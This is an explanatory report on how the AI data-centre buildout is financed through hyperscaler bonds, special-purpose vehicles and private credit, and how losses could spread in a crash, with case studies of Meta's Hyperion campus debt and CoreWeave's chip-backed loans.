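# An AI market crash: how losses could spread through the financial system, and who would bear them

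## How the AI buildout is paid for, and how losses spread

The AI buildout is the construction, mostly since 2023, of large data centres for training and running AI models. *Financing the AI Buildout*, by the Columbia finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), puts the cost of one 200-megawatt campus at about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for the power connection, and $5.6 billion for chips and the equipment around them. A campus of that size draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. Large technology companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits. They now borrow much of the money, often through separate companies set up for a single project. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", where "circular" means that companies which trade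 with each other also finance each other.

If AI companies and their equipment lost much of their value, would the losses stay with their shareholders and lenders, or spread to banks, insurers, pension funds and borrowers with no connection to AI? And would the losses ultimately fall on investors, on stronger technology companies that buy or support weaker ones, or on the public through taxes and electricity bills? Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, because losses can spread widely and still fall only on investors, and a government can rescue a company whose failure would have hurt nobody else.

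### Who builds, who rents and who lends

Hyperscalers are the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Most lists include Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and some add SpaceX. Hyperscalers own many of their data centres and rent others from property developers and infrastructure funds. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that buy AI chips, largely with borrowed money, and rent out the computing power. AI developers, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, use the computers. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that in March 2026 neither had a public credit rating, so neither could have backed a loan for a large campus with only its own promise to pay. An AI developer therefore rents from a hyperscaler, whose good credit satisfies the lender.

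Public bond investors lend directly to the hyperscalers. Banks also lend, but much of the newer money is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and similar lenders rather than from banks or through public bond markets. In a forecast cited by Van Nieuwerburgh, Morgan Stanley expects the hyperscalers' extra computing needs to cost about $2.9 trillion over 2025–2028, with outside investors supplying more than half. Debt would cover about 40% of the total, including about $800 billion from private credit.

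*Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes a common arrangement. Several sponsors set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and owes the debt that paid for it. The sponsors put in some equity, which earns the profits and takes the first losses, and the vehicle borrows the rest from private credit funds and other institutions. The hyperscaler usually holds a minority stake and signs a long lease, and its rent pays the lenders. It may also provide guarantees. The BIS economists call this "shadow borrowing". The hyperscaler has promised to pay for years, much as a borrower does, but the vehicle's debt stays off the hyperscaler's books.

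Accounting rules explain part of the appeal. Under US rules, a company records a lease only when the asset goes into use (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). A lease on an unfinished data centre therefore does not yet count as a liability. The data company FactSet (2026) put these unrecorded lease commitments at about $820 billion for the five hyperscalers. Central banks that also count purchase contracts and guarantees reach totals above $3 trillion or $4 trillion, depending on the method.

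### From cash to debt

*Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, by the former White House economist Jason Furman (2026), reports that capital spending (on buildings, chips and other lasting equipment) took about half of the cash that the five biggest AI spenders earned from their operations in 2024, and 95% over the latest four quarters. New debt paid for about 9% of capital spending in 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026, according to FactSet, the paper's source for the borrowing figures. On roughly $490 billion of spending, 32% is about $157 billion of new debt in a year.

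The companies borrowed a third of the money, even though cash from their operations would have covered all of it with about 5% left over, because they also pay dividends, buy back shares and keep reserves. That 5% is an average, and Oracle spends well over what its operations bring in. In July 2026, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to the lowest level of "investment grade", the category of borrowers that agencies consider fairly safe. Companies have also had to turn to shareholders for money, and Alphabet priced an $84.75 billion share sale in June.

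The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of global investment-grade issuance, as EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports. That would be more than double the 2025 figure, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The US Federal Reserve puts debt for advanced computing at about 31% of investment-grade issuance by non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of the Fed's November stability report. The Fed's share is much larger because it counts many more borrowers than the hyperscalers and measures them against a smaller total.

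*Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, found that private credit loans to AI-related companies had risen from almost nothing to over $200 billion, nearly 8% of all private credit lending. They expect these loans to reach $300–600 billion by 2030. AI borrowers paid on average 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate and other borrowers paid 6.1, so lenders saw AI companies as ordinary risks while shareholders were paying for extraordinary growth. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees infer that either lenders underestimate the danger or shareholders overestimate the profits.

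That inference doesn't quite follow. A lender gets back its loan plus interest however well the borrower does, so a company with a small chance of enormous profits can have expensive shares and a quite ordinary risk of default. The sample is also broad, covering every company that the data provider PitchBook files under AI, big data or cloud technology. The average loan is $169 million, and most of the borrowers are not the companies whose share prices make the news. Lenders have also grown warier since. Furman writes that by late November, investors in the weakest parts of the buildout were charging very high interest rates.

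Most hyperscalers still have little debt relative to their earnings. FactSet finds that four of the five owe about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or less. A fall in AI revenue would strain Oracle, the neoclouds and the special-purpose vehicles long before it strained Microsoft.

### Corrections, defaults and crises

A correction is a fall in market prices, usually defined as at least 10% from a recent high. It makes shareholders poorer, but it need not cause anyone to miss a payment. A default is a borrower's failure to pay what it owes on time. In a financial crisis, lenders lose so much, or fear losing so much, that they stop lending even to sound borrowers, and firms that had nothing to do with the original problem cannot renew their loans.

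A correction can lead to defaults among companies that depend on raising new money, because lower share prices make issuing shares less attractive and scare lenders. Whether those defaults then lead to a crisis depends on who made the loans and how the lenders funded them. Furman illustrates this with the American housing bust. Many people in 2006 thought house prices were too high. Furman argues that the fall became a crisis because financial firms had packaged mortgages into securities with the top credit rating, then used those securities as collateral for overnight loans. Otherwise, the damage would have been severe but limited to housebuilding.

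An AI bust would hurt the economy even without a financial crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues found that after earlier investment booms ended, growth in GDP, the economy's total output, slowed by more than one percentage point on average, with the largest drop after the dot-com boom. They considered the AI boom's size somewhat reassuring, since by mid-2025 AI investment stood at about 1% of US GDP, half as large as the dot-com rise. The size is becoming less reassuring, because Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that if developers build everything they have announced up to 2032, spending will average about 2.8% of GDP a year, a larger share than railways accounted for in the late nineteenth century.

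### What would have to be true for the prices to be right

AI may not be a bubble. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations", but companies sometimes meet such expectations.

For the buildout to pay off, the industry as a whole would have to find customers who pay enough to justify the spending. S&P Global expects the five largest cloud companies to spend about $750 billion in 2026, or 38% of their revenue. The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026) gives S&P's forecast for 2029 as $1 trillion. The payments would also have to come in time. Channelwise reports that S&P expects six hyperscalers to spend more cash than they earn in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Large companies can wait that long, but a neocloud with a loan due in 2028 could fail even if the revenue arrived in 2030.

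Hyperscalers assume their chips will last five to six years, while critics such as the investor Michael Burry say three to four. The campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's example has $5.6 billion of equipment and $2.6 billion of building and power works. If the equipment lasts five years and the building and power works last twenty, the campus must earn about $1.25 billion a year to recover those costs, before paying for electricity, staff and interest. If the equipment lasts only three years, it must earn about $2 billion. The evidence so far favours the longer lives. FactSet reports that rents and second-hand prices for chips three to six years old are holding up, though it adds that this is partly because computing power is in short supply.

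Furman thinks much of the buildout rests on real increases in revenue, which is the best argument for the optimists. But investors can still overpay for useful technology. Simone Lenzu, an economist at the New York Fed, recalls in Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) that Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, was right in the 1990s that computers were raising productivity, and the dot-com crash came anyway. Lenders need less to go right than shareholders do, because they only need the tenant to keep paying rent.

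### Leverage

How much a lender or investor can lose before it fails depends on its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital. An investor that buys $100 of assets with $50 of its own capital and $50 of borrowed money has leverage of 2. If the assets lose value, it still owes $50, so the whole loss comes out of its capital. The capital is gone when the assets fall by 1 divided by the leverage (here, by 50%).

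| Own capital per $100 of assets | Leverage | Fall in assets that wipes out the capital |
|---|---|---|
| $3.33 | 30 times | 3.3% |
| $20 | 5 times | 20% |
| $30 | 3.3 times | 30% |
| $50 | 2 times | 50% |

According to Furman, the firms that held risky mortgage assets before 2008 had leverage of 30 to 40 times or more, while the American business development companies that make many private credit loans have about one dollar of debt for each dollar of equity, or leverage of 2. Leverage is higher on the assets that lenders finance. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that debt often covers 70–80% of the cost of data centre buildings and power works, which is leverage of 3.3 to 5.

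This example combines the two layers. Suppose that a data centre is worth $100 million and owes $80 million to a fund, and that its value falls by 40%. The owners lose their entire $20 million, and the fund loses another $20 million, a quarter of its loan. If the fund has leverage of 2 and holds 5% of its assets in loans that all lose a quarter of their value, it loses 2.5% of its capital. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI loans average 5% of private credit funds' assets, but only about a fifth of funds lend to AI companies. If that average includes funds with no AI loans, the funds that do lend hold about a quarter of their assets in AI loans and would lose 12.5% of their capital in the same fall. That would be a bad year for those funds, but most would survive.

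### Four ways losses spread

Contagion is the spread of losses or funding trouble from one institution or market to others that the first shock did not hit directly. The examples below are invented.

Losses spread most simply through direct loans. For example, a fund lends $100 million to the owner of a data centre. The tenant goes bankrupt, the owner defaults, and the fund recovers $70 million. The fund's $30 million loss becomes contagion if the fund had borrowed from a bank and now cannot repay. The BIS economists note that banks provide funding lines to the special-purpose vehicles. In the ECB's view, a fall in AI assets would not hit euro-area banks hard directly but could reach them through their strong ties to other financial firms.

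Common exposure can cause firms to lose money together even if they have not lent to each other. An insurer might hold a hyperscaler's bonds, securities backed by data centre rents, and a private loan to a neocloud. Its managers may count these as three separate investments, but all three rely on the same AI developer paying its bills and would lose value together if it stopped. A second insurer with the same holdings would take losses at the same time. Lenzu, in Liberty Street Economics, sees this pattern among insurers, asset managers and pension funds, whose holdings overlap across several kinds of AI debt.

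Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that shares in listed data centre owners used to move about half as much as the whole stock market and now move about one for one with it, so they no longer offer much protection when other shares fall. Lending to software firms does provide some diversification. Business development companies have lent these firms about $115 billion, a fifth of all their lending, according to *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), another BIS bulletin. Software firms suffer if AI succeeds and takes their customers, so a lender with both software and data centre loans is unlikely to lose heavily on both for the same reason.

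In a fire sale, one holder's forced selling lowers the price for everyone else. For example, a hedge fund owns $100 million of bonds, bought with $80 million of borrowed money and $20 million of its own capital. Its lender limits its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its capital, to 5. If the bonds fall by 5%, the fund has $95 million of bonds and $15 million of capital, so its leverage rises to 6.3. To get back to 5, it must sell $20 million of bonds, about a fifth of its holdings. The sale lowers the price again, and the next fund hits its own limit. Funds in this position sell whatever they can, which may have nothing to do with AI. The Bank of England found that some hedge funds amplified the autumn 2026 swings in AI shares by cutting their borrowing, with little effect on other markets. But according to Morningstar, the Bank warned that investors might sell government bonds too in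 a worse shock.

The last way losses can spread is through the withdrawal of funding. Suppose a finance company funds sound five-year loans with three-month borrowing. If its lenders hear that it has some AI loans, cannot tell how many, and refuse to renew, it runs out of cash even though all its borrowers are paying on time. Hedge funds that trade British government bonds face a similar risk. By November 2025 they had borrowed nearly £100 billion against the bonds, on terms that they had to renew constantly. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025) explains that the funds might have to sell the bonds in a fire sale if they lost this funding.

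Private credit is better protected from withdrawals. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that most private credit funds lock up investors' money for the life of the loans, around four to eight years. Some business development companies let investors withdraw, however. According to 樊, the Fed found in November 2026 that more money was leaving these companies than coming in, and that they were still limiting withdrawals. The limits keep them from having to sell loans at any price, but investors have to wait for their money.

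## Meta's Hyperion data centre: debt owed by a separate company

Hyperion is a data centre campus that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. It should open in 2029 with about 2 gigawatts of capacity, ten times as much as Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt example. In October 2025, a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet borrowed about $27 billion to pay for it. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this the largest single investment-grade corporate debt issue in US history, and thinks other companies may copy the deal. Meta will be the only tenant, but it does not owe the $27 billion.

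### Who put in the money

Meta (2025) announced the project as a joint venture in which Meta owns 20% and funds run by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, own 80%. Each side agreed to pay its share of roughly $27 billion in development costs, which cover the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. That figure excludes the chips, which would cost more than $50 billion at the prices in Van Nieuwerburgh's smaller example.

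Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and received about $3 billion in cash from the venture. The Blue Owl funds paid in about $7 billion. According to Meta's announcement, part of the money Blue Owl raised would be debt, and Van Nieuwerburgh puts the price of the 80% stake at only about $2.5 billion. He calculates that the project has $27 billion of debt against $30 billion of assets, a debt ratio of 90%. Its assets are therefore ten times the owners' capital, so a 10% fall in the value of the site would wipe out that capital. Meta's own debt ratio was 25% at the end of 2025, using book values.

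MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an anonymous compilation of documents and press reports, also gives a lower debt share of 78%. That figure treats the whole $7 billion as equity on top of the bonds. If the bonds supplied part of it, some of the money is counted twice, so 90% is probably closer.

Beignet borrowed $27.3 billion, about as much as the entire campus costs. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025) describes Beignet as Meta's partner, which suggests that it borrowed for Blue Owl's side of the venture. Blue Owl's 80% share of the costs is $21.6 billion, which is $5.7 billion less than Beignet borrowed. The bonds pay 6.58% interest, about $1.8 billion a year, and Meta pays no rent until the campus is finished. The extra $5.7 billion would cover about three years of interest, roughly how long the bondholders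 have to wait for the first rent.

Pimco, a bond fund manager, bought about $18 billion of the bonds and has since sold around half of them. MTS reports that the asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion and that only a few investors took part. S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's AA-. No other agency rated them, which is unusual for such a large issue.

### The rent and the $1.12

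Meta's first lease lasts four years, and Meta can renew it four times. If it renews every time, it will stay until 2049, when the last of the bonds fall due. It can leave in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045, and it can also give up only part of the campus. As long as it stays, its rent pays the bondholders.

The cushion is thin. The finance professor Karl Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, reports that the vehicle will have $1.12 in cash for every $1 it must pay on its debt. He takes the figure from Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, while MTS traces the same number to an unofficial reconstruction of S&P's report on the bonds, so it may not be exact. If it is right, the cushion is 12 cents out of $1.12, and a fall of about 11% in the cash coming in would use it up:

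$1.12 × (1 − 0.107) = $1.00

For comparison, MTS says that lenders to power stations that sell at market prices usually want $1.40 to $1.50.

Suppose Beignet pays only interest until 2029 and then repays the bonds in equal yearly amounts over twenty years. It would owe about $2.5 billion a year and have about $2.8 billion to pay it with, leaving $0.3 billion to spare.

A fall in the market price of computing power would not cut this income, because Meta's lease fixes the rent it owes regardless. This is why lenders accept a smaller margin of income over debt payments here than at a power station. A late opening would be more dangerous, since the rent starts only when construction ends. Beignet could also fall short if Meta left some of the buildings. According to MTS, Meta reportedly has eleven leases, one for each building. If the rent were the same on all eleven, giving up one building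 would leave $1.02 of income for every $1 of debt payments due, and giving up two would leave 92 cents. In the second case, Beignet would depend on selling the empty buildings, and on Meta's guarantee, to pay off enough debt for the remaining rent to cover the payments.

### Who pays if Meta leaves

Few investors would lend for 24 years against a lease that the tenant can end after four. Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If Meta does not renew the lease, the site goes up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if it sells for less than an agreed amount. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, up to 2045, when Meta has its last chance to end the lease. If Meta renews then, it must pay rent until the bonds mature.

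The first exit is the riskiest for bondholders because Beignet will have repaid so little by then. With the equal yearly payments assumed above, it would still owe about $24 billion in 2033. In the table, the guaranteed floor is $25 billion and Meta gives up the whole campus. The floor, sale prices and cap are invented, and sale costs are left out.

| Outcome in 2033 ($ billion) | Sale price | Meta's payment | Bondholders receive (owed 24) | Owners receive |
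|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site sells above the floor | 28 | 0 | 24 | 4 |
| The site sells below the floor and Meta pays the whole shortfall | 15 | 10 | 24 | 1 |
| The same sale, but a cap limits Meta's payment to 6 | 15 | 6 | 21 | 0 |
| The same sale, but Meta is bankrupt and pays nothing | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

In the second row, Meta pays $10 billion and the bondholders lose nothing, even though Meta owns only a minority of the building and does not owe the debt. With the cap, the bondholders lose $3 billion, or 12.5%. If Meta cannot pay at all, they lose $9 billion, or 38%.

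Nobody outside the deal can be sure whether the third row is possible. Meta announced that its payment is capped but gave no figure, and only large investors who agree to keep the terms confidential can read the offering documents. MTS cites Michael Cembalest, a JPMorgan strategist, as saying that the guaranteed amount stays above the remaining debt at every exit date. If he is right, and the cap is no lower than that amount, bondholders are safe as long as Meta can pay.

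The fourth row is an example of wrong-way risk, the risk that a guarantor is weakest when its guarantee is called on. Meta is most likely to leave if demand for AI computing has collapsed. Few other companies would then want a 2-gigawatt campus in rural Louisiana, and Meta's own AI investments would also be doing badly. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that hyperscalers with too much capacity may move work from rented data centres to ones they own, so the rented ones could empty first.

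### Why Meta does not report the debt

The bonds are Beignet's debt, and Meta treats the venture as a separate company in which it has a 20% stake. Meta owes rent, and the lease goes on its balance sheet once the campus is in use. Even then, the liability covers only the years that Meta is "reasonably certain" to stay. If that means only the first four years, the rent comes to about $11 billion at $2.8 billion a year, compared with $56 billion over twenty years.

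The short lease also means Meta doesn't have to account for the building as a purchase. Accounting rules treat a lease as a purchase if it covers most of the building's useful life, or if the payments add up to nearly the building's full value. A four-year lease on a building that could last thirty years is far too short to qualify. The guarantee also stays off Meta's balance sheet, because Meta may never have to pay anything under it.

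Van Nieuwerburgh objects that Meta is certain to owe either the later rent or a payment under the guarantee. This is a little too strong, because Meta would owe neither if it left and the site sold for more than the floor. But his main point holds, because the bondholders accepted the exit clause only in return for a guarantee that should repay them if Meta uses it. Meta can therefore treat its departure in 2033 as a real possibility in its accounts, even though the bondholders have little reason to care whether it leaves.

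Keeping the debt off its balance sheet is expensive for Meta. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed directly at a rate at least one percentage point lower, and that the difference will add over $5 billion in interest over the life of the bonds. Meta pays for this through its rent. In return, it can leave if its plans change, and it looks less like a company that owns a lot of heavy infrastructure. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the second benefit is worth far more than the extra interest, because shareholders pay more per dollar of profit for software companies.

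The economists Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov coined the term "shadow borrowing" for such arrangements in a BIS note, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). The term does not imply that anyone is hiding the debt, and Meta announced both the lease and the guarantee. Meta avoids a large upfront bill but takes on years of running costs.

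The BIS economists see three ways in which trouble could pass from such a vehicle to its lenders. The vehicle might be unable to replace a loan that falls due, private credit funds might become less willing to make this kind of loan, or someone might call on the guarantees. The first poses little risk to Beignet, because its bonds run until 2049. The second would hurt the next project more than this one. The main weak point is therefore the guarantee. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) found that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were paying for a rising share of AI infrastructure, so more lenders now depend on guarantees like Meta's.

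The sums are large. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets. S&P counted $675 billion of leases that companies had signed but that had not begun. Meta's share has grown very quickly:

| Date | Meta's leases signed but not begun |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $103.8 billion |
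| End of March 2026 | $182.9 billion |
| End of June 2026 | $279.0 billion |

The first figure comes from Meta's annual accounts, as reproduced by edgar.tools. Those accounts show only $25 billion of operating lease liabilities on the balance sheet at the same date. The second is from Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), and BTW Media reports the third. Meta signed about $68 billion more in data centre leases in July. BTW Media notes that these leases are not current debt, and that a signed lease does not prove the data centre is running. Meta will be able to use the buildings in return for its rent, but it has promised to pay whether or not AI turns out to need them.

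### Two vehicles with the same tenant

Meta has a similar arrangement for a campus in El Paso, Texas. It owns 20% of the venture, and funds run by BlackRock own the rest. A vehicle called Sopaipilla has raised about $12.5 billion in bonds to help build the campus. An investor who owned both Beignet and Sopaipilla bonds would have lent to two companies for sites in different states, but both companies would depend on rent from Meta.

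On 30 October 2026, S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit rating from stable to negative, which means it may lower the rating within about two years. Schmedders reports that S&P made the same change for Beignet and Sopaipilla, although neither campus had run into trouble of its own. This is an example of common exposure, because someone who owned both campuses' debt and Meta's ordinary bonds would have had three investments affected by one decision about Meta.

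S&P was worried about Meta's spending. *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (IANS, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that Meta has fewer ways than its peers to make money from AI. S&P expected Meta's capital spending to reach $140 billion in 2026 and more than $225 billion in 2027. It forecast that Meta's debt would rise from about 0.1 times its yearly earnings in 2025 to more than 1.0 times in 2027. *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives S&P's forecast for 2028 as 1.3 times, partly because of leased data centres. S&P therefore counts some of this borrowing, even though accounting rules keep much of it off Meta's balance sheet.

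If S&P lowered Meta's rating by one step, Meta would still be well inside investment grade, and MTS expects Beignet's rating would fall from A+ to A. But bonds can lose value without any missed payments. If investors demanded a yield one percentage point higher, the market value of Beignet's bonds would fall by about 8%, or $2.2 billion, on the repayment schedule assumed earlier. An insurer that plans to hold the bonds until 2049 could wait to be repaid, but a bond fund might have to sell at the lower price if its own investors wanted their money back.

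### How safe are the bonds?

The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), an opinion article by Sa-Pyung Sean Shin, argues that deals like Hyperion ignore a lesson of the 2008 crisis about moving risks off balance sheets. The comparison is fair on transparency, but Beignet has no equivalent of the overnight loans that did so much damage in 2008. It has borrowed until 2049 and will repay the debt gradually, so a few bad months in the bond market cannot bankrupt it.

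The tenant, Meta, also makes a lot of money. It reported revenue of $64.6 billion and operating profit of $13.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). Even if profits stayed at that level, Beignet's yearly debt payments of about $2.5 billion would equal less than 5% of Meta's yearly operating profit. Operating profit was 37% lower than a year earlier, but AI was not the only reason. Meta had also set aside an undisclosed amount for a legal penalty, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026).

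Investors are also paid for the extra risk. Meta could be solvent and still pay Beignet bondholders too little because of the cap, a risk that owners of Meta's ordinary bonds don't face. In the table above, this would cost Beignet bondholders 12.5%. Their bonds pay a percentage point more interest than Meta's ordinary bonds, and by the first exit date in 2033 that would add up to more than 7% of the original investment, over half of the loss. If the cap never reduces Meta's payment, they will have earned more than Meta's other lenders while relying on the same company.

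These are good reasons to think that Hyperion alone would not cause a crisis. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues judged that the risks of the whole AI boom to financial stability "appear moderate". But the argument that Meta can easily afford its rent gets weaker with each lease it signs. By the end of July, Meta had signed about $347 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Spread over 18 years, that would be about $19 billion a year, or more than a third of operating profit at the latest quarterly rate. Meta is also spending more cash than it brings in. EconoTimes' *S&P Keeps Meta's AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative* (2026) reports that Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter. S&P forecasts a deficit of $71 billion for 2027.

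Meta could close that gap and still pay all its rent by cutting its planned 2027 capital spending by about a third, which would save more than $71 billion. Hyperion's bondholders would probably welcome the cut. The companies that sell chips and computing power to Meta would lose sales, and their lenders might lose money. As Schmedders argues, a large customer can hurt many investments at once by spending less, even if it meets all its existing commitments.

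## CoreWeave: loans secured on chips

Hyperion's lenders have a claim on rent from Meta and on a building that could last thirty years. Lenders to a neocloud usually have a claim on chips, which lose value much faster, and the neocloud may be losing money. CoreWeave, the best-known example, had revenue of $16 million in 2022 (Fortune, 2025) and $5.1 billion in 2025. By mid-2026 it owed about $35 billion.

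### From a contract to a loan

CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* explains how the company borrows. A customer first signs a contract to pay for a fixed amount of computing power over several years. CoreWeave puts the contract into a subsidiary, which takes out a "delayed draw" loan, paid out in stages as the subsidiary buys and installs the chips. The customer's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loan, and CoreWeave keeps what is left. If the payments stop, the lenders can take over the subsidiary and nearly everything it owns, including the chips and the contract.

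In May 2024, CoreWeave arranged a $7.5 billion loan secured on chips. Schmedders lists funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle among the lenders, along with CDPQ, which manages pension money in Quebec. CoreWeave later raised the limit to $7.6 billion, and at the end of 2025 it owed $5.0 billion on it. It must repay each instalment within five years of receiving it. Interest and fees come to about 10% a year, compared with 15% on its first such loan, in 2023, and 9% on those it arranged in 2025.

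CoreWeave also guarantees these loans, so lenders can pursue the parent company if a subsidiary's contract and chips are not enough to repay them. But a large loss at one subsidiary would weaken the guarantee behind all the other loans. In CoreWeave's (2026) second-quarter results, about 90% of its debt was "recourse" debt, on which lenders can claim against the company as a whole.

### When the loan outlasts the contract

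Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to Schmedders, up from 62% in 2024. Microsoft is very unlikely to go bankrupt, so the main danger is that it won't renew its contracts. CoreWeave is becoming less dependent on Microsoft. At the end of 2025, no customer accounted for more than 35% of CoreWeave's backlog (the revenue it expects from signed contracts), compared with 85% a year earlier. But its other customers include most of the leading AI developers, few of which can pay as reliably as Microsoft.

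Customer contracts can also end before the loans do. Schmedders found that one CoreWeave loan, separate from the $7.5 billion facility, runs about 24 months longer than the average contract backing it.

The loan in this example is invented. A neocloud with a three-year contract buys $100 million of chips. It borrows $80 million for five years at 10% interest, and repays it in five equal yearly payments:

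$80 million × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) = $21.1 million

When the contract ends, two payments remain. The balance is what those payments are worth at 10% interest:

$21.1 million ÷ 1.10 + $21.1 million ÷ 1.10² = $36.6 million

If nobody else rents the chips, they must sell for about 37% of their original price to repay the loan, after selling costs. The table assumes that chips lose the same amount of value every year until they are worthless.

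| Useful life of the chips | Resale value after three years ($ million) | Lender's loss on the $36.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 50 | None |
| 5 years | 40 | None |
| 4 years | 25 | 11.6 (32%) |
| 3 years | 0 | 36.6 (100%) |

The lender is safe if the chips last five or six years, as the hyperscalers assume, but loses at least about a third if they last three or four, as critics such as Burry argue. The neocloud may not have to sell the chips. It could find another customer willing to pay $21.1 million a year plus running costs, or its parent company could cover the shortfall under its guarantee. A five-year contract would cover every payment in the example. CoreWeave's average contract lengthened from four years to five during 2025, but many of its contracts could still be shorter than that.

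### How long do chips last?

Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, by Stefan Hepp, who teaches entrepreneurship there, argues for caution. Faster chips displace existing ones every two or three years, and Hepp writes that nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth. A house usually holds its value for decades, so a mortgage lender has a much better idea of what it could recover if the borrower defaults.

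In his letter to shareholders, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, says he expects four generations of Nvidia chips to run side by side. The oldest, Ampere, came out in 2020. CoreWeave has an obvious interest in this view, but the rents and second-hand prices that FactSet reported give it some support, and customers are signing five-year contracts.

Both sides could be right about the technology. An older chip is still worth running if its rent exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep. But its owner might replace it sooner if power is scarce, because a newer chip can do more computing with the same electricity.

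However, the evidence that chips have long lives comes from a time of shortage. Intrator said in August 2026 that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). Lenders would most likely have to sell chips during a glut, so today's prices are a poor guide to what they would get.

Overestimating how long its chips last would also hurt CoreWeave before it defaulted on any loan. In the second quarter of 2026, it deducted $1.4 billion from its profits for depreciation (the loss of value of its equipment over time) and similar costs. If the assets lasted two-thirds as long as it assumes, that charge would be 50%, or $0.7 billion, higher, which would more than double its net loss for the quarter. In June, it had property and equipment valued at $46.7 billion on its books and $5.0 billion of shareholders' capital, so an 11%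 fall in the value of the property and equipment would wipe out that capital.

### If several neoclouds failed together

If one neocloud failed, its chips might sell at close to the normal price, but if several failed, their lenders could set off a fire sale. Suppose that four neoclouds each have the loan in the example above. After three years, each owes its lender $36.6 million and has chips worth $50 million, and each lender's sale lowers the market price by 15%.

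| Order of sale | Sale price ($ million) | Lender's loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50.0 | 0 |
| Second | 42.5 | 0 |
| Third | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 30.7 | 5.9 |

Each of the four lenders would have been safe if its borrower had been the only one to fail. The falling price of chips could also cause more failures. Whoever bought the cheap chips could rent them out for less, so other neoclouds would have to accept lower rents when their contracts ended. Lenders would offer smaller loans for new chips because resale prices had fallen. A neocloud that needed both new loans and high rents might then default, and its chips would go on sale too. Hepp describes a similar risk if several large AI developers stop honouring their contracts at once.

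Several things could slow this process. Customers with existing contracts must keep paying the agreed price even if the market price falls. CoreWeave's chip-backed loans limit its borrowing based on what the equipment cost, so a fall in resale prices would probably affect its next loan more than its existing ones. A hyperscaler that still needed computing power might also buy the chips cheaply, which would limit the fall in their price.

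Lenders may also prefer not to move the chips. CoreWeave rents most of its data centres, so a lender that seized its chips would still need a building and electricity to run them. The easiest solution might be for another operator to take over the chips where they are and pay the landlord. That would avoid dumping them on the second-hand market, but the operator would offer a low price if it knew the lender had few alternatives.

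Hepp estimates that specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets, compared with about $520 billion of ordinary hyperscaler bonds. If lenders lost half of the $35 billion, the $17.5 billion loss could ruin funds that specialise in such loans, but it would be small relative to the rest of the buildout's debt.

### What Nvidia has promised

In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until early 2032, in a deal worth $6.3 billion. The deal helps CoreWeave borrow and keep buying chips from Nvidia, which makes all the chips it uses. It costs Nvidia little as long as CoreWeave's capacity is sold out.

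Nvidia has promised to rent computing power that CoreWeave cannot sell, which would keep some money coming in after a customer left. It has not promised to buy the chips at a set price or to repay CoreWeave's lenders, so Hepp goes a little too far in writing that Nvidia has in effect guaranteed the residual value of its own hardware. The promise also might not help if a customer under contract could not pay, at least until CoreWeave could cancel the contract and treat the capacity as unsold.

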